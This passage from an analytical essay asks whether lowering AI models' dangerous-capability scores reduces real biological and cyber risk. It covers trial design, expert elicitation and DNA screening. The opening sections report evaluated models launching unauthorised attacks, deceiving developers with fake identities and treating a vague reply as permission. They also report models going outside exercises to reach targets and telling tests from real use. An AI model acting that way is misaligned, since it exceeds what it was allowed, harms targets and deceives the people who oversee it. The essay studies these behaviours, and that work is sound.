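The percentages combine disposition and skill, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% could mean that it attempted an attack in 30% of runs and succeeded in about a fifth of those attempts, or that it attempted one in 6.5% of runs and nearly always succeeded. Greater skill could explain almost all of the difference from GPT-6 Astra in the first case and almost none of it in the second. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often, such as deceiving developers with fake identities,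 so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, although it could sometimes finish the 32-step network attack when AISI told it to.

Disposition is also hard to reduce to one number. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. But OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right if the model follows rules better in most settings but worse in this one. AISI adds that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate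 of how often it would attack real systems.

#### Changing the disposition without removing the skill

The clearest evidence that disposition can change by itself comes from Anthropic, which ran several models in a simulation of the situation behind its most serious incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not set out to make the newer models worse at hacking. It suspects that changes in training made them less likely to explain away signs that a target was real. It found some support for this, but no single root cause.

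Going from 80% to 30% is a 62.5% fall in harmful actions. To get the same result by weakening the model, a developer would have to cut the success rate of its attempts by 62.5%, which might be difficult with agents that keep trying. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which left plenty of time to recover from mistakes. A developer can also combine the two approaches. If an agent attempts an attack in 80% of runs and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, it does harm in 72% of runs. Cutting attempts to 30% of runs lowers this to 27%, and halving the success rate as well lowers it to 13.5%.

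Anthropic is cautious about the drop to 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in the replication. Anthropic's pre-release testing had also failed to predict the original incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its own tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. A low measured rate of bad behaviour may therefore be as uncertain a guide to real-world risk as a low capability score.

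Lowering an agent's skill could also change what it tries to do. Anthropic's models were supposed to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target, and they went outside the exercise to get it. A weaker agent will fail at more of its assigned tasks, and some agents seem to look for another way when they get stuck. If so, a treatment that lowers skill could make each unauthorised attack less likely to succeed but also make agents attempt more of them. No published test appears to have checked for this.

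The agents also needed an opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four incidents of this severity. All four occurred during exercises in which Anthropic had told a model to hack something, and the model lacked the safeguards that customers' models have. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

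## What evidence would tie a lower score to lower risk?

The most direct test would randomly assign people to use the original model, the same model after the developer has lowered its score, or the internet alone. Everyone would attempt the same task, such as making a harmless virus or planning an attack on a fictional target, and the researchers would count how many succeed in each group.

Suppose 15% of people complete the task with the original model, 10% with the lower-scoring version and 8% with the internet alone. The original model added 7 percentage points and the lower-scoring version adds 2, so the treatment removed about 71% of the uplift and cut completion by a third. Without the internet-only group, nobody could tell whether the remaining 10% came from help the model still gives or from what people can do without it.

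It isn't clear whether anyone has run such a trial. Active Site compared people who had models with people who didn't. Anthropic's trials with biologists compared successive models, which differ in far more than one score. Amazon came closer by repeating its planning trial after it tried to remove radiological uplift, but it had changed the training data and the content filter together.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also recommend three conditions in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, but theirs are people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether users contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. Adding it here would be useful for planning tasks. If the lowered model did much worse alone but its users did just as well, they were probably getting the missing knowledge elsewhere.

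*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials of this kind and lists several ways such trials can go wrong. Participants assigned to work without a model may secretly use one, people in different groups may share what they learn, and a developer may update the model during the trial. The remedies include fixing the model's version and monitoring what participants use.

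Secret use of other models is a particular problem for a trial of score-lowering, because participants who find the lowered model useless have a reason to open a rival chatbot at home. That would make score-lowering look less effective than it is. But a real attacker could also switch to a rival. A fourth group, allowed to use the lowered model and any rival, would show how much of the benefit remains when people can switch.

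### How many people would it take?

For a trial that counts successes, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates with the original and the lowered model. The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate in a two-sided test. For a fall from 15% to 10%, the formula gives about 680 people per group, or more than 2,000 across three groups. Active Site recruited 153 people. With that many split equally into three groups, researchers would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the fall.

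Completion falls by a third in each row below, but the number of people needed varies enormously.

| Completion with the original model | Completion with the lowered model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | about 95 |
| 15% | 10% | about 680 |
| 6% | 4% | about 1,860 |

In the Active Site trial, 5% to 7% of novices completed the core tasks, so a repeat with the same models would be close to the bottom row. Researchers could choose an easier task, or they could grade participants' plans, since a score contains more information than a pass or a fail. If plan scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 250 people per group. Amazon's trial had 527 planners in all, so a trial of this size looks feasible. Its result would still be a proxy for what people can do in a laboratory.

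The comparison with the internet needs a larger trial. If a trial with 680 people per group observed completion rates of 15%, 10% and 8%, the share of uplift removed could still be anywhere from about a third to all of it. Detecting the difference between 10% and 8% would take about 3,200 people per group.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a non-significant difference doesn't establish that a model with lowered scores gives people no more help than the internet alone. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a difference would be harmless and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If 8% of people complete the task in both groups, showing that the rates are within three percentage points of each other requires about 1,400 people per group.

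#### Which mistake is worse?

Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least 95% power and only lenient corrections for multiple tests, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about false alarms and sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05.

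Both positions make sense, but for different questions. Missing an effect is the more serious mistake when researchers ask whether a model is dangerous. The stricter threshold is better suited to testing whether a treatment has made the model safer, because a developer who sees a benefit that isn't there may relax other protections. At a threshold of 0.005 and 80% power, detecting a fall from 15% to 10% takes about 1,160 people per group.

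Detecting a very dangerous model takes far fewer participants than detecting a small effect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. If a model raised the completion rate from 3% to 15%, a trial would need about 140 people per group for 95% power. A trial designed to detect a very dangerous model would therefore usually be too small to show that a modest reduction in a model's score had helped.

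### How close does a test without people come?

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) reports a study with no human participants, though its title seems to suggest this kind of evidence. In the paper, "uplift" means a change in benchmark results when the way people access a model changes, for instance when a filter checks the model's answers. The study tested refusals and filters rather than reducing what a model knows.

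In the setup, a biology question first goes to a commercial model, which may refuse. If the model answers, a separate filter checks the draft and can allow it, add a warning, remove parts or block it. Mahato measured selectivity, which is the share of potentially dangerous questions that the whole system restricts minus the share of matched harmless questions it restricts. A system that blocks everything has a selectivity of zero.

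Two of the six combinations of model and filter met the study's criteria. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, which refused all 47 dangerous questions and 21 of the 47 harmless ones, a selectivity of 55 percentage points before any filter acted. One filter added nothing, and the other restricted two more harmless questions, which lowered selectivity to 51 points. Neither filter could have stopped a dangerous question, because the model had already refused them all.

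On 104 new pairs of questions, the two systems again restricted dangerous questions more often than harmless ones. But one restricted 30% of the harmless questions and the other 40%, both above the study's limit of 20%. Mahato then tested whether language models could judge what information remained in an answer after editing. The models judged the direction of a deliberate change correctly at most 59% of the time, and the study required 90%. Mahato therefore does not claim that the safeguards reduce biological risk.

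A three-group trial should separate the treatment's effect from that of other safeguards. If the original and lowered models both refuse every dangerous request, the two groups using them will do equally badly and the treatment will look useless. If the developer adds a new filter only to the lowered model, researchers may mistake the filter's effect for the treatment's. They could avoid both errors by running the comparison once with the safeguards off and once with the same safeguards on both models. The first run would measure how much help the treatment removes, and the second would measure how much protection it adds to the existing safeguards.

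### Predicting uplift from scores

Large trials are too slow to repeat for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using past trials to work out how uplift relates to benchmark scores. The method is regression, which finds the weights that best fit existing data:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Uplift here is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. Once researchers have estimated the weights, they can predict a new model's uplift from its scores. They would still run human trials as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

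There isn't much data to fit yet. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists nine uplift ratios, seven of them from Anthropic, and they are noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but a later report gave the same model 1.5 on the same kind of task. The model's uplift on a virus-reconstruction task was 1.3. Its benchmark scores can't explain these differences, because the model was the same each time.

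More trials would reduce the noise but not the main weakness. Suppose scores in virology and general reasoning both rise from 20% to 60% across five ordinary models, while uplift rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Each extra percentage point in virology then goes with 0.025 more uplift. A developer now removes virology knowledge from the best model, which lowers its virology score to 40% but leaves its reasoning score at 60%. The regression on virology predicts that uplift will fall to 2.0.

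The prediction is right if virology knowledge produced the uplift. If general reasoning produced it, the treatment hasn't reduced uplift, which stays at 2.5. Data from the five ordinary models can't show which is true, because none of them combined strong reasoning with weak virology. Adding the reasoning score to the regression doesn't help, because the regression fits the data equally well with all the weight on virology, all of it on reasoning, or any split between them.

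Real scores aren't perfectly correlated, but the problem is similar. METR's article on the Active Site trial notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. With more models, researchers might eventually be able to use the small differences between scores to separate their effects, though the estimates would be unstable. Even then, a deliberate treatment might change a model in ways that ordinary training doesn't. The prediction could also err in the other direction if a treatment damaged useful skills that the benchmark didn't test.

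The regression needs pairs of models that differ only in the treatment, with uplift measured for both. O'Brien and colleagues trained similar pairs by filtering biology out of one model's training data and leaving it in the other's. Those models were probably too weak to help a novice much, so the comparison would need far more capable ones. Each pair would need its own trial with people, but after several trials a developer might be able to predict the next treatment's effect on uplift from scores alone.

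### Asking experts

Murray and colleagues use expert judgement to fill the gaps between benchmark results and harm. Their method has six steps.

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into numbers that somebody can estimate, following the expected-harm formula.
3. Estimate those numbers for a world without AI, from historical records where possible.
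4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, which at present are mostly benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each number would change with a model at a given level on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation, which gives a range of likely harm instead of a single figure.

In the fifth step, the experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve and estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, discusses them with the others and then revises them. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also experiment with using language models as experts.

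The result is a curve linking benchmark performance to expected harm. Using this curve to compare a model before and after its scores are lowered could exaggerate the fall in risk, because the method encourages experts to infer a model's broader abilities from the tasks it can solve. That inference is sensible for ordinary models, where success on a hard hacking task is a sign of general skill. But a developer who removes one area of knowledge may lower the score while leaving most of the general skill in place.

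The method also assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. A treated model might fail a task of medium difficulty because it has lost the relevant knowledge, yet pass a harder one on another subject. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't fit the method, because Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks made up of many small questions. For a treated model, it would be better to tell the experts what the developer removed and what remains, and ask them directly how much an attacker would lose.

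The experts' answers would still need checking. In one test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention and knew the field, but not that experts can predict what a new model will do. Forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would complete Active Site's core tasks. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before future uplift studies, which would show how far to trust the method. A three-group trial would be a particularly good test, because experts would have to predict the effect of the treatment itself.

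#### Dollar figures for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply a simplified version of this method to cybercrime. They estimate the yearly harm that AI would add if a model were publicly available through its developer's service. They measure capability by how many of ten attempts at the 32-step simulated network attack the model completes.

| Attacks completed, out of ten | Estimated harm added by AI per year |
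|---|---|
| 6 | $67.9 billion |
| 2 | $55.9 billion |
| 0 | $49.9 billion |

These figures are illustrative because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and didn't convene the expert panel that the full method requires. The benchmark result affects only two of their ten kinds of attack, ransomware and data theft against large companies. For those two, each extra completed attempt out of ten adds $3 billion. The estimates for the other eight stay the same whatever the result, so the $49.9 billion that remains at zero completed attempts is an assumption. If a treatment also made the model worse at phishing or fraud, the estimate would not include that benefit.

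Assumptions about defenders affect the risk estimate as much as the score does. The table's figures include no benefit to defenders from AI. If defenders' AI cancelled a quarter of the harm that AI adds through the simpler kinds of attack, the top figure would fall from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion. Reducing the model's completed attacks from six to two would lower it by about the same amount.

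Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum standard that would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack even once within 100 million tokens. A developer could reduce its model's completed attacks from six to none and no longer need those safeguards, although the estimated harm would still be $49.9 billion. Ten failures in ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

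#### No figure for biology

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to estimate risk numerically. They divide an attack into six stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, enhancing it, preparing it as a weapon, delivering it and avoiding detection. The Virology Capabilities Test mainly informs the enhancement stage. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with preparing or delivering a weapon, so even an exact measurement of how much virology skill a model had lost would provide only part of the information needed for an estimate.

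There is also almost no data to check an estimate of biological risk against. Breach reports and records of software flaws can show that a cyber estimate is wrong, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often they happen, how often they succeed or how many people they typically kill. Righetti published estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Anterola and colleagues wouldn't necessarily disagree with such figures, but they regard them as structured expert opinion that no record of attacks can confirm.

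They say it would help most to have expert estimates of how much AI adds at the acquisition, preparation and delivery stages, with the uncertainty stated. If a developer lowers a model's virology score, those estimates would show how much of the attack the treatment doesn't affect. They wouldn't show how much uplift the treatment removes from the stage it does affect, so they would complement a trial.

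### Cost and timing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to a METR article by one of the trial's authors. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The article argues that cost is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial well. Benchmarks are expensive too. The article puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million.

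A trial large enough to detect a fall from 15% to 10% would need 2,040 people, which would cost about $25 million at Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant. This estimate is probably too high, because most of Active Site's costs were fixed and, according to METR's article, adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. But some of those fixed costs would rise at this scale, since thirteen times as many novices couldn't all work in the same laboratory at once.

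The article proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks developers rely on between trials. Each round could also include a version of one model whose scores have been lowered. Six months may be a long time in this field, but a trial of a treatment such as filtering could stay useful for longer than a trial of a model. If filtering halved uplift in two successive generations, developers would have some reason to expect a similar effect in the third. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives reason for caution even then, because it treats a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and users.

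The proposal depends on a company being able to correct its mistakes. If a closed model turns out in a trial to be more dangerous than expected from its scores, the company can tighten the safeguards. It can't recall an open-weight model, so the trial would have to come before the release. Developers of open-weight models therefore most need early evidence that a treatment works, but waiting for a trial would delay their releases by months.

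### What could incident records add?

Records of real attacks would avoid the artificial conditions of a trial. Murray and colleagues consider reports of incidents involving AI too scarce at present for robust statistics, and old reports may be of little use for judging new models. Anterola and colleagues think reports required by the EU's AI Act and by SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, could become invaluable for estimating cyber harm. To help establish whether a lower score means lower risk, a report would need to include which model the attacker used, at which step, whether the answers were correct, and what the attacker did when the model failed.

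Cybercrime is common enough that some predictions about it can be tested. In one scenario, Murray and colleagues predict that ransomware attacks per criminal group will increase substantially once models reach top scores on BountyBench, a benchmark based on finding and exploiting software flaws. They expect the increase to be large enough for firms that monitor attacks to notice. If models reached those scores and the increase never appeared, that would be evidence against the assumed link between the score and the harm.

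If it did appear, the cause would still be uncertain, because models and patterns of attack are changing quickly. Deliberately reducing one skill while others kept rising could, in principle, help identify the cause. But attackers can switch models, so the effect might not be visible unless every comparable model lost the skill at about the same time. For this kind of analysis, Murray and colleagues advise tracking the best open-weight and the best closed models together.

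A company could get a cleaner comparison by releasing the lower-scoring model to randomly chosen accounts first and counting how much misuse its monitors detected in each group. This would measure detected misuse rather than harm, and an attacker with several accounts could get access to both versions. It could still show whether people with bad intentions gave up, kept trying or switched to tasks that the change hadn't affected.

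Even perfect records of rare catastrophes would provide almost no information about a treatment's effect. Suppose a treatment lowers the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1% to two-thirds of 1%. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in 20 years would rise only from 82% to 87%, so 20 years without one would be very weak evidence that the risk had fallen. Detecting the change by counting epidemics, with the same 80% power as before, would take nearly 12,000 years at each level of risk. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. A record of 25 years without a catastrophe would rule out only a constant yearly chance above about 11%.

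Failed attempts and early warning signs are more common than catastrophes and could provide some of the missing data. Suspicious DNA orders, blocked requests and abandoned plots might show at which stage people fail and whether they asked a model for help. If most would-be attackers gave up while trying to obtain materials, and few had asked a model about virology, a lower virology score would probably have made little difference to them. If many failed because a model's instructions were wrong, making models less accurate on that subject would look much more worthwhile. However, governments and companies may keep many of these cases secret, and the attackers they catch may be less capable than the ones they miss.

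## Is lowering a score worth doing while its effect is unproven?

Developers release new models every few months, but proof that lowering a score reduces risk could take years, and for rare catastrophes it may never come. They therefore have to decide whether to lower scores without knowing how much it helps.

One argument for going ahead is that even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a lot. In Righetti's scenario where AI helps many more people make a virus, there is a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, which is 25,000 expected deaths a year. If lowering every leading model's virology score had a one-in-ten chance of cutting that risk by 5%, and otherwise did nothing, it would still save an expected 125 lives a year. Lowering the scores could also take little extra computation, since the most demanding filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried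 added less than 1% to the computation for training.

The problem with this argument is that it would justify almost any cheap precaution. If better screening of DNA orders had a 50% chance of cutting the same risk by 10%, it would save an expected 1,250 lives a year, ten times as many as filtering. Screening is the better choice if only one can be done, but often both can, because AI engineers would do the filtering while DNA companies and governments would do the screening.

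Another reason to act early is that safeguards take time to build. RAND (2026), announcing a report on AI-enabled biological attacks, warns that waiting until the risks are undeniable would leave a dangerous gap in protection. The hardest of the defences it recommends would take more than four years, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Safeguards inside AI companies are quicker to build but still take months. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build a system that finds ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached that goal in October.

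Data filtering is especially hard to postpone because it has to happen before training. A developer who later learns that a model is dangerous can add a new refusal in days, but would have to train the model again to leave dangerous material out of its training data.

Removing knowledge is most attractive for open-weight models, where refusals offer little protection. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found that their abilities were comparable to those of leading models and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. She doubts that anyone will ever build completely tamper-proof safeguards. Restoring filtered knowledge is harder than removing refusals, though further training or giving the model a paper can bring the knowledge back. Filtering also helps less if another open-weight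 model already has the same knowledge.

### What could it cost?

The most obvious harm is to legitimate research. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safety filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic cut those false blocks by about 85% in August 2026 and began to give vetted life scientists more access in September. It could do this quickly because the filters are separate from the model. If the company had instead left the biology out of the training data, the model would lack that knowledge for every user, including people developing vaccines.

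Supporters of filtering can answer that a developer could offer the filtered model to everyone and a complete one to vetted researchers. Guerra proposes something similar for biological data in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), with tiers of access that let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. But two versions cost more to train than one, and somebody could steal the complete model. A scientist with the filtered version could also paste in the relevant paper, which would help with a known topic but probably not with finding an unexpected connection between two fields.

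A low score can also lead a developer to drop other protections. Suppose refusals and filters stop 80% of harmful requests, so that 20 out of every 100 get a useful answer. Removing half of the model's dangerous knowledge reduces this to 10. If the developer sees the low score and switches off the other safeguards, the number rises to 50, which is worse than the original 20. Keeping the safeguards avoids this, but they cost money and annoy customers, so a developer may well want a reason to remove them.

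Effort may also go to whatever is easiest to measure. Virology questions have answer keys, but there is no agreed test of how much a model helps with delivering a weapon. Chatbot scores also leave out biological design tools, which are AI models that propose DNA or protein sequences rather than text. Removing virology knowledge from a chatbot does not change what these tools can do. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change what an existing virus targets or help it evade drugs.

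This objection applies less to data filtering than to treatments that developers tune against a benchmark. A filter selects documents by subject, so it can remove material that no test question covers. But whoever chooses the subjects may choose the ones that have benchmarks.

### Would screening DNA orders do more?

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The main advantage of screening over lowering a score is that it doesn't depend on which model the attacker used, since someone who switches to a rival chatbot still has to get the DNA.

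OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed an open letter urging the US government to make screening and record-keeping universal among companies that sell DNA and manufacturers of DNA synthesis machines. The letter, as quoted by Hindustan Times, calls screening "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available". AI developers have an interest in promoting a safeguard that mostly affects other businesses, but they may still be right about its value.

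Lists can miss altered or novel threats, and AI could make this weakness worse. According to ScholarPeer, researchers used open-source protein-design software to produce variants of dangerous sequences that screening tools didn't reliably catch, then patched the gap. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists will be inadequate once designing novel organisms becomes relatively easy, an ability it considers well beyond today's most advanced AI systems.

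So the comparison favours screening, mainly because it restricts access to a material the attacker needs. But lowering a model's scores can also make screening harder to evade, provided that developers remove knowledge of how to disguise a DNA order along with the virology.

### Several partial barriers

RAND argues more broadly that no single safeguard will stop every attacker, so each stage of an attack should be made harder. Its strategy has nine parts. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands screening of materials and customers. Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three aim to deter attacks by giving early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly to outbreaks. The strategy covers only disasters about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

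*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), by RAND researchers, includes techniques for removing information among its priorities, along with filters for biological design tools and better checks before DNA synthesis.

Several partial barriers can together stop most attackers. If three barriers each stop 30% of attackers, and they work independently, only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get through. The combined effect is smaller if the barriers tend to stop the same people. If all three stop exactly the same people, 70% get through, the same as with one barrier.

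That extreme case is plausible, because a trained biologist might not need the chatbot and might also know how to order DNA without arousing suspicion. RAND therefore recommends different measures for different attackers. A lone person with few resources may fail without information or materials. Guerra says that model safeguards alone won't slow a sophisticated state weapons programme, but that the prospect of early detection and attribution might. Lowering a score is one of the measures suited to weaker attackers.

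A model that doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question alerts nobody unless somebody is also monitoring the questions. When a filter blocks a request or a DNA company rejects an order, by contrast, somebody can record the attempt and investigate. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's view that signals which look ambiguous alone, such as questions to several models and orders placed with several suppliers, can reveal a pattern when investigators combine them. However, a model that doesn't know the answer may give the attacker a confident wrong one and delay them by weeks.

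### Ruling a danger out

A low score can be good evidence that a model is safe, because a model can't provide information it doesn't have. A high score is only weak evidence of danger, since a model with that information may still be unable to help a novice succeed.

Suppose experts think, before any testing, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A test gives high scores to 95% of dangerous models, but also to 60% of harmless ones. A high score would raise the estimated chance of danger only to 28%, while a low score would reduce it to 3%.

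| What the experts know | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| It scored high | 28% |
| It scored low on a thorough test | 3% |
| It scored low on a careless test | 20% |
| It scored high, and a treatment that works half the time then lowered the score | 14% |

The result depends heavily on elicitation. Suppose careless testing gives 40% of dangerous models a low score, and 40% of harmless models also score low. A low score then provides no information about whether a model is dangerous, so the estimate stays at 20%. The problem is getting worse because, as the International AI Safety Report (2026) points out, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit.

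The last row covers a model whose score was deliberately lowered. The model scored high before treatment, so its chance of being dangerous was 28%. If the treatment always lowers the score but removes the danger only half the time, that chance falls to 14%, which is still nearly five times as high as for a model that scored low from the start. The new score provides no further evidence about the danger, because it would be low whether or not the treatment worked.

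If the treatment worked nine times in ten, the chance would fall to about 3%, and the treated model would be as reassuring as the naturally weak one. But we would need some other kind of evidence to find out how often the treatment works.

### When a test becomes a target

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. It can happen even when a developer is honest. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of a treatment, all of which leave the model's true accuracy at 35% on a 100-question test, and keeps the version with the lowest score. If luck affects each version's score independently, the lowest score will be about 26% on average. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, even though the chosen version works no better than the other 19. On a second test with fresh questions, the model would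 score about 35%.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) describes an older version of the problem. It compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability, so developers could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Hazardous knowledge, measured by WMDP, also rose with general ability. A model that scores low on WMDP without unlearning is therefore usually also weak at planning and correcting mistakes, but a model that has undergone unlearning may keep those abilities.

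Developers can partly restore the test's independence by withholding some of its questions from the people who design the treatment. Li and colleagues did this, but their withheld questions were similar to the public ones. More demanding checks include a different answer format, a serious attempt to retrain the lost skill, and a trial with people. Ideally, an outside group would choose the checks, because a developer who knows them in advance can tailor the treatment to them too.

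A proposal from OpenAI raises the same issue for a much broader measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards before their models exceed agreed capability limits. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations.

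OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. If exceeding a limit brought expensive duties, companies would have a reason to seek ways to report a better number. Perplexity would also be a poor measure of most score-lowering treatments. Hazardous virology is a tiny share of all text, so a model could lose that knowledge with little change in its overall perplexity.

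### Where do developers draw the line?

Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds can be based on what the model can do (capability-based) or on how much harm it could add (harm-based). Anterola and colleagues compare cyber thresholds of both kinds.

| Developer and level | What puts a model at this level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
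| OpenAI, Critical | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale | Harm |
| Anthropic | The company dropped this category from its policy in February 2026 | None |

Anthropic still tests cyber skills, but its policy doesn't commit the company to adding safeguards at any set level. For biological weapons, it relies mostly on trials with people.

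A capability-based threshold is easier to check with a test, so it is also easier for developers to target. A harm-based threshold requires the developer to explain how a lower score would affect attackers. That explanation may rest on weak assumptions, and it may be harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

The choice of baseline also matters. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). This avoids overlooking a series of small increases that each look harmless compared with the previous model. But it would also give Google full credit for removing help that an attacker could get from a rival. OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses risk.

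In April 2026, a new version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. It also has alert thresholds just below the critical levels, to show when a model may soon reach one. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgement with little outside accountability.

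#### Precaution in practice

Developers already strengthen safeguards when they can't rule out a danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that can use a computer, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

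OpenAI took the same approach to a cyber threshold. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still preparing. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the precaution turned out to be justified, at least by OpenAI's own criteria.

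These precautions can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power. A developer who could rule out a danger by lowering a score might avoid some of that expense. This gives developers a good reason to invest in removing dangerous skills, but also a reason to accept a low score too readily.

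By November, OpenAI was asking for more than test results. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before each stage of a model's development. The company now also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who had lowered a score would have to explain in the safety case why the skill is gone, and a reviewer could ask for the results of attempts to restore it.
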